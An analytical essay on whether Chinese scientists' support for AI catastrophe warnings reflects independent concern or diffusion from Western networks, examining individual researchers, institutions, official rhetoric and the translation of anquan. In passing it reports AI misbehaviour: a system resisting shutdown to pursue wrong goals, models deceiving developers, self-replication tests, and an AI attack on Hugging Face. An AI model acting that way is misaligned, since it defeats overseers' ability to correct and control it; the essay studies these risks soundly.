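Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, divided by the sum of the three products. The probability that concern stays within a privileged group falls from a third to about 3 per cent. Even a reader who started at 80 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other two hypotheses, would end at 20 per cent. So a broad list is strong evidence against the simplest form of the origin version.

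But the list, however long, can't show whether evidence or networks led these experts to their concern, because both explanations predict it equally well. Deciding between them requires findings that one explanation predicts better than the other, and there are at least three kinds to look for.

Early texts are useful evidence of independence because their writers couldn't have picked up the concern from a network they had not yet met. Different reasons for the concern are also useful evidence, since someone who merely repeats a conclusion usually repeats the argument for it too, while someone who has thought it through tends to add or drop a step. So is risky dissent, such as a warning that annoys an employer or an objection to the network's own leaders, because people who only want to belong have little reason to take that risk.

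*When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) argues that agreement indicates knowledge only if knowledge explains it better than luck, a shared bias or a common interest does. Miller gives the example of a 1956 report on atomic radiation that leading American geneticists wrote for the National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed considerably about safe doses but hid their disagreement, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

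Miller names three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation for people's agreement. They must come from socially diverse backgrounds and rely on several lines of evidence that seem to point the same way. They must also share standards of evidence and basic concepts, since otherwise they may only appear to agree.

Under Miller's last condition, scientists need a shared vocabulary before their agreement can mean much. Critics who make the diffusion rejoinder treat such a vocabulary as a sign that Chinese scientists borrowed their opinions, but alone it does little to show whether they did. It is more useful to look at what particular people wrote and when.

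### Huang Tiejun's hopeful beginning

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the first organisations in China to develop large language models. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article he wrote about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one by imitating the brain in hardware or in simulation. Such a machine would have faster components than a brain and could learn from huge amounts of data. It could work without rest, cooperate with any number of others, and repeatedly improve itself.

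Huang wrote this eight years before the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, and much of it resembles the Western reasoning about why advanced AI could escape control. But his conclusion was hopeful, because he expected a superbrain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and to help them overcome the limits of their bodies. He admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

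The article shows that Huang was interested in superintelligence early on, but not that he was alarmed by it. He accepted that such a machine was possible, as Olle Häggström's reasoning requires, but left open whether it would be dangerous. By the time he became more worried, Western warnings were already easy to find. He was also drawing on Western thought in 2015, when he ended the article with a line from Alan Turing, translated into Classical Chinese. Western writers had discussed self-improving machines since the 1960s.

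In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on technical defences against the risks of artificial general intelligence, one of the earliest substantial discussions of the subject by Chinese researchers. It came out before ChatGPT and the dialogues. The group named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". These correspond roughly to an earlier Western division of the field into assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (making it dependable) and specification (giving it the right goals).

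Chinese and Western researchers may have divided the problem the same way because it naturally divides that way, or because Huang's group had read the Western papers. The rest of the paper is less familiar. Huang's group proposed using evolutionary algorithms to give a machine human values, then wrote that this would be extremely difficult and that only a full emulation of the brain would achieve it. The essay's criticism of the paper as meandering and possibly confused is fair, but people who were only repeating the Western literature would probably have produced something tidier. The paper reads like the work of researchers who had picked up some of the vocabulary and were thinking for themselves about how to use it.

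Huang's later remarks also mix the two. He divides AI risks into sudden ones, like the first atomic bomb, and slow ones that are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the flood of poor machine-written text among the slow ones. The comparison seems to be his own, but he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, so by then he was in contact with the Western campaign. He has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, meaning researchers should speed up work on defences rather than hold back capabilities.

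Huang probably gave up little by signing the pause letter, even though he was a leader of a laboratory that built such models. The letter would have stopped only work on models beyond GPT-4, which Chinese laboratories were still trying to match. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but his own institution has not been a major producer of safety research.

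### Zhang Bo's route from unreliable machines

Zhang Bo helped found AI research in China. He was among those who set up Tsinghua's group on AI and intelligent control in 1978, and he spent two years at the University of Illinois for that work. Organised concern about AI catastrophe did not exist in Illinois at the time, so he can't have picked it up there, though a critic might count those years as American training.

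Zhang's worry came from his dissatisfaction with the technology. He divides the history of AI into generations. The early expert systems, which applied rules that people had written, were rigid and could do little. Deep learning, which finds patterns in data, can do much more but is not robust, controllable or explainable. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data and avoids these faults. But he also thinks that intelligence and control conflict, because a machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" to become intelligent.

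In a speech at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, Zhang said people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly," he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." Zhang reasoned from the failures of existing systems that more capable ones would be worse, whereas the usual Western argument starts from a future machine far more intelligent than people and works back to what engineers should do now. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops what he calls subjective consciousness.

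Of the three scientists the essay studies, Zhang provides the best evidence that the concern arose independently. He had his own reasons for it before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable, and he is not listed among the signatories of the first three dialogues. But much of what he feared in 2022 was fraud with faked videos, and he then dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons, so his concern only partly overlaps with fear of catastrophe. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress that they are unsafe.

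### Zhou Bowen and borrowed concepts

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, fits the claim that the concern spread from Western circles much better. He worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade, then led AI at the online retailer JD.com. He says he has thought about artificial general intelligence since 2016, but he only recently began to speak publicly about safety.

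His best-known idea, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He presented it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published an influential post with a similar graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures. According to the essay, METR's work may have influenced him. His laboratory's plan for safe general AI, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", adapts a scheme by the American computer scientist Judea Pearl. One part of the plan, in which a model keeps revising its understanding of human values, resembles Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

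However, borrowing a graph doesn't make Zhou a non-discriminating reflector. The Shanghai laboratory has become one of the most active centres of safety research in China under his direction, and he could have stopped at the slogan if he had only wanted to sound responsible. Concordia AI reports that the laboratory has tested 18 advanced models for dangerous abilities, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. The risk management framework behind these tests resembles those of foreign developers, but the results depend on what the models do. Goldman treats separate experiments as a clear case of independence because each can produce a different result.

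*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also suggests that some Chinese experts may comment on AI safety in order to join a supposed global class of far-sighted technologists, and treats this as more plausible the more recent and less substantial their engagement is. By that test, the motive explains little about Zhang Bo, who has criticised deep learning for years, but it may explain a good deal about people who signed one statement and wrote nothing else.

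Many of the leading Chinese signatories also studied or worked in the United States. Ya-Qin Zhang has an American doctorate, and Yao taught at Princeton until he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Such a background makes it easier to read English-language arguments and to know the people who make them. It doesn't show that anyone accepted the arguments uncritically, and thousands of Chinese computer scientists with similar careers haven't signed any such statement.

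### The organisers and the repeated names

The published signatory lists for the first three IDAIS meetings overlap, as do those of the public statements. The 29 signatures from people at Chinese institutions came from only 17 people. Eight of the twelve who signed in Venice had already signed in Beijing six months earlier.

The 17 also have close institutional ties. Six have posts at Tsinghua, three have led or chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, and two work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He Tianxing, who first signed in Venice, works at two institutes where Yao is dean. He may well have formed his own view, but a reader can't assume so. Huang Tiejun signed only the Beijing statement, which came out of a meeting his own academy helped host.

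The organisers also sign the statements. Four people from the Safe AI Forum and the chief executive of FAR.AI, where the forum began, were among the 33 signatories in Venice. The forum's two founders and FAR.AI's chief executive had also signed both earlier statements. This is not improper, since they presumably believe what they signed. But their job is to bring about agreement on extreme risks, so their signatures are not further evidence that scientists have become worried.

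Goldman recommends looking at experts' interests, and cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for reports with non-profit sponsors. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which protects it from the most obvious influence of this kind and counts against the interest version of the charge. But IDAIS does not name the forum's donors alongside that policy, and a charitable donor can also care which conclusion scientists reach.

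Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, has a similar position within China. It brings Chinese and foreign experts together, and it worked with the Shanghai laboratory to write the laboratory's risk framework. One of its staff also helped write Bengio's international safety report. Concordia's reports of growing consensus among Chinese experts can be accurate, and its staff attend many of the events the reports describe, but it is reporting partly on its own work.

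The same caution applies to what American organisations write about Chinese opinion. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of the Chinese safety community in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They conducted dozens of interviews and conclude that several leading figures appear genuinely concerned. Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement, and Carnegie later held a workshop in Shanghai with Concordia and two Tsinghua institutes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements and policies, cites the Carnegie paper, so a claim that appears in both may come from a single source.

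### How China came to have a safety association

Singer and colleagues give the best evidence that Chinese discussion began early, and also that it later depended on foreign models. They cite a small group of scientists who were concerned in the late 2010s and two early documents. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

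All this happened before the extinction statement and the dialogues, so Chinese concern can't have begun with Western invitations in 2023. It could still have had an earlier Western source, since the late 2010s came after the wave of alarmed Western books and articles that Pamela McCorduck described. A call for human control can also rest on many worries besides extinction.

From 2023 the foreign influence is much easier to trace. Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit, where the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that would test advanced models. In June 2024 Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become that institute. In February 2025 the China AI Safety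 and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions, appeared at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its backers, including Fu Ying, presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

The association exists mainly to deal with foreigners. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely because China wanted a place in international discussions. According to Concordia AI, an official of the national planning commission publicly confirmed that support for the first time in July 2025.

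Chinese companies borrowed policy wording from abroad too. In December 2024, seventeen of them signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these closely mirror commitments that developers around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that year, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul version has fulfilled it. The similarity is good evidence that the wording spread to China, but a company can copy a pledge without sharing the belief behind it, so these documents are poor evidence of what anyone there fears.

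Yet the association's founders kept raising catastrophic risk after many governments had lost interest in it. In January 2025, France and India set up their own institutes without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. At the Paris summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", while the Chinese association circulated a document calling for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Talking about investment would have pleased the founders' hosts more. But the founders still agreed with Bengio and the other scientists they knew, so their persistence is better evidence of independence from Western governments than from Western researchers.

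They have also disagreed with those researchers. Bengio has warned that publishing the inner workings of powerful models could help people misuse them. In an article about the association's launch, Fu Ying replied that such openness makes problems easier to find. Her reply suggests she was not simply following Bengio. But most leading Chinese developers release their models openly, so her position suited the country's industry and probably carried little risk for her at home.

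Zheng Nanning, who voiced concern more recently, is harder to classify. A former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, he briefed China's top leaders on AI in April 2025. That July, at the country's main AI conference, he warned that an AI system in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", and that countries that rushed to deploy AI would weaken human oversight for a temporary advantage. Concordia AI believes he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. He may have reached this view on his own after seeing models begin to improve themselves. He may also have absorbed it from the people around him, among whom it was by then common, since Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the same forum. His warning went against the conference's general enthusiasm for development, though political limits on speech make it hard to tell how much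 courage this took.

The history of these institutions supports the objection that concern spread from Western circles more strongly than the writings of individual scientists do. Chinese experts appear to have worried about control for their own reasons. They then seem to have taken much of their language about extinction, their red lines and the design of their institutions from an international network that some of them had helped build. The Chinese signatures clearly represent several independent opinions, but far fewer than one per signatory.

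### Whether a borrowed worry is a bad one

Even if every Chinese signatory had learned the worry from a Western colleague, the worry could still be correct. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. *The Archimedean Urge*, an essay on this kind of argument, points out that all our beliefs depend on accidents such as birthplace and education. If that were enough to discredit a belief, nobody could keep any. The essay also notes that philosophers have recently become more willing to take seriously doubts based on a belief's origins, so it would be too hasty to dismiss every such doubt as a fallacy.

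Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, shows how the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In his example, he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Someone else might believe that the baby is a boy because his family has always preferred boys. He would have believed this whatever the baby's sex, so anyone who learns why he believes it should stop relying on his word, even though he could still be right.

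Both the origin version and the diffusion rejoinder depend on showing that the concern has a cause of this second sort. Status anxiety would be one if it made people fear intelligent machines regardless of how safe the machines were. A wish to belong to an international elite would be another. If Yao is worried because nobody can prove in advance what a neural network will do, the cause of his worry is a fact about neural networks, whether he noticed it himself or Russell pointed it out to him.

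Defenders of the reply from breadth can add that ideas in every science spread through networks. Deep learning itself spread from a few research groups, several of them in Canada, to students, conferences and companies around the world. It works no less well in Beijing if a Chinese professor learned it from a Canadian. If contact between scientists disqualified their agreement, no science could have an acceptable consensus, because scientists in every field read each other's papers.

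However, an engineer in Beijing who learns a method from Toronto can run it and see whether it works, so a useless method soon stops spreading. Nobody can test in the same way whether advanced AI will one day kill most people. A mistaken forecast, or mistaken reassurance, can therefore spread among intelligent people for decades without any result to disprove it. The comparison with technical methods is most convincing for concerns that researchers can check, such as whether present models deceive their developers or help people make weapons, and least convincing for estimates of the probability of extinction.

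Critics of the worry also read, teach and cite one another. The privilege charge appeared in an American newspaper in 2016, and by 2023 a leading scientific journal had printed a version of it. The critics who make the charge could have reached it separately or learned it from one another, so their number should be discounted as evidence in the same way as the number of people who signed the warnings.

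## Whether Chinese warnings express the same worry

Professors in Beijing and Montreal can sign the same sentence about loss of control with different dangers in mind. If they do, the Chinese signatures are weak evidence of concern about AI catastrophe, even if the signatories reached their views independently. Even if both professors fear the same thing, the one in Beijing could be unusual in China for having that fear.

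### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents, as in food safety, and "security" for protection from enemies, as in national security. Chinese speakers also use *anquan* for public order and for "political security", which in official language chiefly means the security of Communist Party rule.

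A Chinese regulator can describe it as a failure of AI *anquan* when a chatbot resists being switched off, helps a thief break into a bank's computers, or tells a user about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An English-speaking engineer would call the first a safety problem and the second a security problem, and would probably not call the third a fault at all. An official who reports progress on AI *anquan* may therefore mean only that models now refuse more political questions.

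Translation tends to hide that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". On 15 September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China puts equal emphasis on AI development and "security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). "Security" and "safe" almost certainly both translate *anquan* here.

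China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. But the official meaning has widened. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a passage on public security and public safety. An expert interviewed by China Media Project took this as the first direct reference to AI safety in such a high-level document, and stressed that it concerned public safety rather than what models may say. Public safety covers riots and road crashes as well as AI escaping human control, so the passage brought official language only somewhat closer to that of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

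The ambiguity can also help the worried scientists. A researcher who studies how models deceive their developers can present the work as AI *anquan*, a cause the government already supports.

### How to read a public warning

The Chinese state limits what people may say in public, so a reader has to consider how a warning could have hurt or helped the person who gave it. Western executives also choose their words with investors and regulators in mind, but they lack the state's power to remove critics' posts from a whole country's internet.

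The audience matters most, because a warning to foreigners can win goodwill and a place in negotiations, while a warning to Party officials or ordinary Chinese readers brings no such reward. A domestic warning is therefore better evidence of what the speaker believes, or of what the leadership wants people at home to believe. For the same reason, it helps to compare the Chinese and English versions of a text. The Chinese version of the statement signed at Ditchley Park was at least as strong as the English, but safety comes first only in the English name of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

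Once China's top leaders have used a phrase, it becomes safe for others to repeat, so the date of a warning matters. MIRI records that Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that there would be a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind". That was three years before Xi Jinping, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, called for measures against loss of control. China's ambassador warned the same Security Council meeting about AI turning into "a runaway wild horse", so Zeng wasn't defying his government. But his warning went well beyond the ambassador's, and he wasn't repeating an official line.

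Interpreting an expert's statement also requires knowing whether the leadership has already settled the question. In August 2025 the government published a plan for AI to reach more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A Chinese expert who asks for a general slowdown is arguing against that plan. Few do, but this is poor evidence that the others are unworried. An expert who says that development must continue may believe it, but would have reason to say so either way.

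*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) explains that Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary measures. A speech or a set of recommendations shows that officials have noticed a danger, while a binding rule shows that they are prepared to make companies act on it.

### Why Chinese worries may be different

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in September 2026 that American safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. He writes that the existential threat is "not central to Chinese AI policymaking, nor a part of Chinese tech culture". In 2015, Sam Altman of OpenAI called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Chan finds no Chinese founder who talks that way.

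According to Chan, the main reason is a disagreement about timing. The leading American companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and their leaders think the process might soon run beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have fewer advanced chips and believe rapid self-improvement is a long way off. Chinese officials seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan, users who become dependent on AI companions, and unrest that might threaten the Party. Most of China's binding rules deal with such problems. Companies must register new public models, put them through tests before release, and label AI-generated content.

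Chan's account counts against Stephen Cave's mechanism for the origin version of the privilege charge. Chinese AI founders are rich, mostly male and presumably proud of their intelligence. If fear for one's standing were enough to produce the worry, they should worry as much as their rivals in San Francisco, yet Chan doesn't hear the worry from them. His account does give some help to a critic who thinks the worry comes from Western culture, although his explanation is about chips and forecasts, not culture. That explanation also fits poorly with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which those educated in Asia expected machines to outdo people sooner than other respondents did. Company heads may be less impressed by AI than researchers are, and many of the researchers in that group were not Chinese.

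The Chinese public seems less worried as well. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 per cent of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The article says this is because Chinese companies have focused on practical uses, most of their leading models are free, and people who have seen their country modernise within a lifetime tend to expect new technology to improve their lives. It also reports that some parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep the models harmless.

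The figures are about AI in general, and someone can expect large benefits while fearing a small chance of disaster. Censorship also makes the optimism harder to interpret. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared concern about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites' attacks on machines. And China has no independent labour unions, which in the West have been among AI's loudest critics. The article's title therefore has at least two possible answers, that China has few doomers or that its doomers have learned to keep quiet.

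### Why they may overlap

Chan himself describes two dangers that have begun to trouble Beijing. One is cyberattack, especially since April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with much greater hacking abilities. The head of China's main security agency then gave a rare public warning that AI-led attacks could reach critical infrastructure. The other is AI that acts beyond human control. Chinese state media widely covered the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, and a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration later cited such incidents when he warned of "extreme loss of control".

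Xi and other leaders have made similar remarks for some time. MIRI has collected several, though it campaigns for an international agreement and picked the quotations that encourage it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the last one below from the state news agency Xinhua's account of a meeting in Shenzhen.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
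| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | Reckless competition could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore |
| Early 2026 | Xi Jinping | Communist Party leaders | AI must not "spiral out of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | World AI Conference, Shanghai | "forestall loss of control" |
| November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump, Shenzhen | "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

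Xi's remark to Party leaders is the only one of his in the table made to a purely domestic audience. It is also the vaguest, because a technology that put millions out of work could also be said to spiral out of control. In the Shanghai speech, he asked more specifically for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", which is close to what the dialogues' signatories had requested in Venice two years before. He did not say what would happen if people lost control, and the quoted passages do not mention extinction.

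On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Guo, it updates the official classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards. The framework is non-binding guidance for companies and agencies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has a more detailed risk framework, which sets red lines, and lower yellow lines that serve as early warnings, for self-replication and deception as well as for misuse. Researchers who design a test for self-replication are clearly thinking about AI escaping human control, even if *anquan* may also mean other things to a censor.

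The most striking warning appeared around 16 November, two months after Chan wrote, in the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) had already described safety as rising on Beijing's list of priorities, though still tied to competition between states.

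*Qiushi* is written for Party members, so the warning was addressed to a domestic audience. It also describes the classic Western fear almost exactly. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning appeared four days before Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", so the leadership may also have been preparing Party members for an agreement.

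Chan's point about timing is also less secure now. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suspects that Chinese companies now expect AI as capable as people but not yet AI far beyond them. That would explain why even the frankest of their leaders talk about misuse. In November Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist of the internet company Tencent, told a conference in Hong Kong that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* quotes him demanding that Chinese companies and all others that publish their models take this seriously. Yao used to work at OpenAI, so some of his concern may come from his time there.

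### "Existential risk" as an American term

In September 2025 the state newspaper China Daily printed Dong Ting's commentary *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy republished. Dong writes that scientists and officials repeatedly agree at conferences that AI might threaten human survival, then go home and compete as before. Dong asks why, if the threat were truly existential, even survival can't unite people.

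Dong argues that governments and companies now compete to define AI risk. Nobody can yet prove whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, so each promotes the definition that suits it. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" directs attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems, and makes the companies that build them look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. European officials prefer "trustworthy AI", which builds on their experience in regulating data. Companies favour the safety benchmarks on which they do well.

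This is the privilege charge in the form that warnings about AI catastrophe serve the interests of those who give them, made here from Beijing and applied to states as well as firms. It shows that not all non-Western views support answering the charge by pointing to how widely the worry is shared. If Chinese scientists who share the worry count as evidence, so should a Chinese scholar who sees American interests in the vocabulary used to express it.

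Dong acknowledges that China also has a strategic phrase, that AI safety is "a global public good", and that this phrase challenges Western dominance of the subject. The dialogues' signatories used the same phrase in the title of their Venice statement. By Dong's reasoning, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell therefore signed a statement titled with a Chinese slogan, which makes it harder to argue that the dialogues only carry ideas from the West to China.

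Continued rivalry is little evidence that a threat is exaggerated, because states have also failed to cooperate against real dangers, including nuclear weapons. Dong accepts that research and safeguards remain necessary "regardless of how risks are defined". The commentary also does not represent a common position at the Tsinghua center, whose deputy director, Xiao Qian, wrote in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI".

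Some Chinese writing supports what Dong says about the origin of the term. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), an August 2026 column for the website Sina Finance, explains to general readers why AI might end humanity. It takes its definition of existential risk from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, its case for the moral importance of that risk from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and its forecasts from an American essay, *Situational Awareness*. A Chinese reader who became worried after reading this column would have been convinced by the same few Western authors.

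The foreign ministry's best-known remark also concerned American motives. On 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He was answering a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had asked for slower development and in the same essay called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger". Guo's remark was therefore not necessarily a dismissal of the danger of AI, or of any slowdown. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". China released its updated safety framework on the same day as Guo's remark, and a day later Guo himself called for stronger safeguards to prevent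 AI from "getting out of control".

Chinese officials can use the same fear to criticise a rival. When the Trump administration sought unrestricted military use of American AI, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that such choices "risk technological runaway", according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*. He may have meant it, but a warning that embarrasses a rival is weaker evidence of sincere concern than one that inconveniences the speaker's own side.

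### The panel on Capitol Hill

Bernie Sanders questioned two Chinese and two Western signatories together on a panel on 29 April 2026, so their views can be compared directly. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript.

Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for extinction was an exaggeration. Max Tegmark thought the chance of ending civilisation was much higher if development continued without regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put it above 50 per cent if nobody acted. Zeng Yi agreed that the danger was real but gave no number. He said he had backed the call to stop superintelligence because nobody has the scientific evidence or the practical means to keep it safe enough. He also argued, from Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of mathematical proof,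 that guaranteeing an AI's complete safety may be impossible. Those results don't rule out proofs about particular systems, so his inference is weaker than he suggested, but his worry is clearly about the technology.

Zeng and Krueger fear the same event but explain it differently. Krueger described a system with slightly wrong goals that resists being switched off so that it can keep pursuing them. Zeng thinks the trouble starts with people. His institute sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human behaviour, which models learn from human data. He has said that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. He proposes that people treat other animals better so that AI can learn compassion from human behaviour, and he has cited the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming in support. Western engineers may find the proposal impractical, but the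 difference suggests that Zeng has thought about the problem for himself.

Xue Lan's answers were further from the Western ones. When Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate the risks of AI, Xue listed its laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, its temporary measures on generative AI, and some voluntary commitments by companies. None of the laws he named was written to stop an AI system from escaping human control. The scenario he called "frightening" was that a few countries and companies own the most powerful tools and the rest of the world has nothing. Critics who make the privilege charge could share that worry. Xue has signed warnings about catastrophe, but we can't tell from them how much of his concern is about losing control of AI.

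American critics discounted the two men largely because they were Chinese. Fox News reported that Sanders was attracting scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". That description has some basis, since Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng is a member. The Washington Post criticized Sanders's "AI cooperation fantasy" in an editorial. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

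A scientist's nationality can therefore be used either to support a warning or to discredit it. People cite Zeng in answer to the privilege charge because he is not a Western technologist and has no obvious share in their interests. Bessent finds Zeng's advice suspect because he is outside the West, and China would gain if American companies slowed down. Amodei's critics in Beijing reason the same way about him. Such suspicion can justify checking a claim more carefully, but it can't show that the claim is false. Bessent's position later shifted in practice. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November he was defending talks with China on testing advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

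### How far the signatories speak for China

In December 2026, at a Hong Kong forum that Tsinghua organised with two other universities, several senior Chinese experts rejected new calls by Amodei and Altman to slow AI development. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI, said that development came first and that China should not restrict it because of "certain worries". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, advised people to follow evidence and the market rather than influential figures with their own interests. He regards AI as an engineered system, not a force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reports both speeches.

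Gao made one exception: he would restrict systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design. The Beijing red lines were meant to forbid nearly the same systems. So even an expert who puts development first recognises the danger, though he wouldn't slow everything else because of it.

Xue Lan chaired the discussion. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he too preferred close monitoring of models to a slowdown. This puts one of the best-known signatories closer to Gao and Gong than to Tegmark on what to do, although his view of how soon the danger may come is more like Tegmark's.

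The signatories' influence at home is also uncertain. Their safety association has limited resources, as AI Frontiers points out, and students at Tsinghua and Peking universities ranked AI last among existential threats. But Xi and the editors of *Qiushi* now use language that mainly Zeng, Andrew Yao and a few colleagues used in 2023. The signatories may have persuaded them, or they may have responded independently to the incidents of 2026.

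## Whether more countries means less privilege

Andrew Yao in Beijing and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto live under different governments, but both have won a Turing Award, spent decades at leading universities, and can get a minister to listen with little trouble. A critic can accept that each man has his own good reasons to worry about AI catastrophe and still object that they belong to the same social class, even though they come from different countries.

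### Four kinds of breadth

The Chinese signatures make the list broader in nationality. Signatories can also differ in class (their wealth, schooling and access to power), in profession (what they do and who pays them for it), and in their exposure to the harms AI systems already cause. A list can become much broader in one of these ways without becoming broader in the others.

| Kind of breadth | Someone who would add it | Version of the charge it bears on |
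|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A computer science professor in Beijing | Origin, if the critic blames Western culture; voice, as between countries |
| Class | A self-taught programmer in a poor district | Origin, if the critic blames high status; voice |
| Profession | A retired academic with no company ties | Interest |
| Exposure to present harms | A person whom a faulty algorithm has cut off from welfare | Voice and priority |

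To test Stephen Cave's idea that high standing produces the worry, a researcher would need to study people who know AI well but have little standing. Such people are hard to find because the schooling that teaches someone how neural networks work also tends to raise their standing. Junior engineers from minor universities would come closest, but surveys of researchers who publish at the leading conferences miss most of them.

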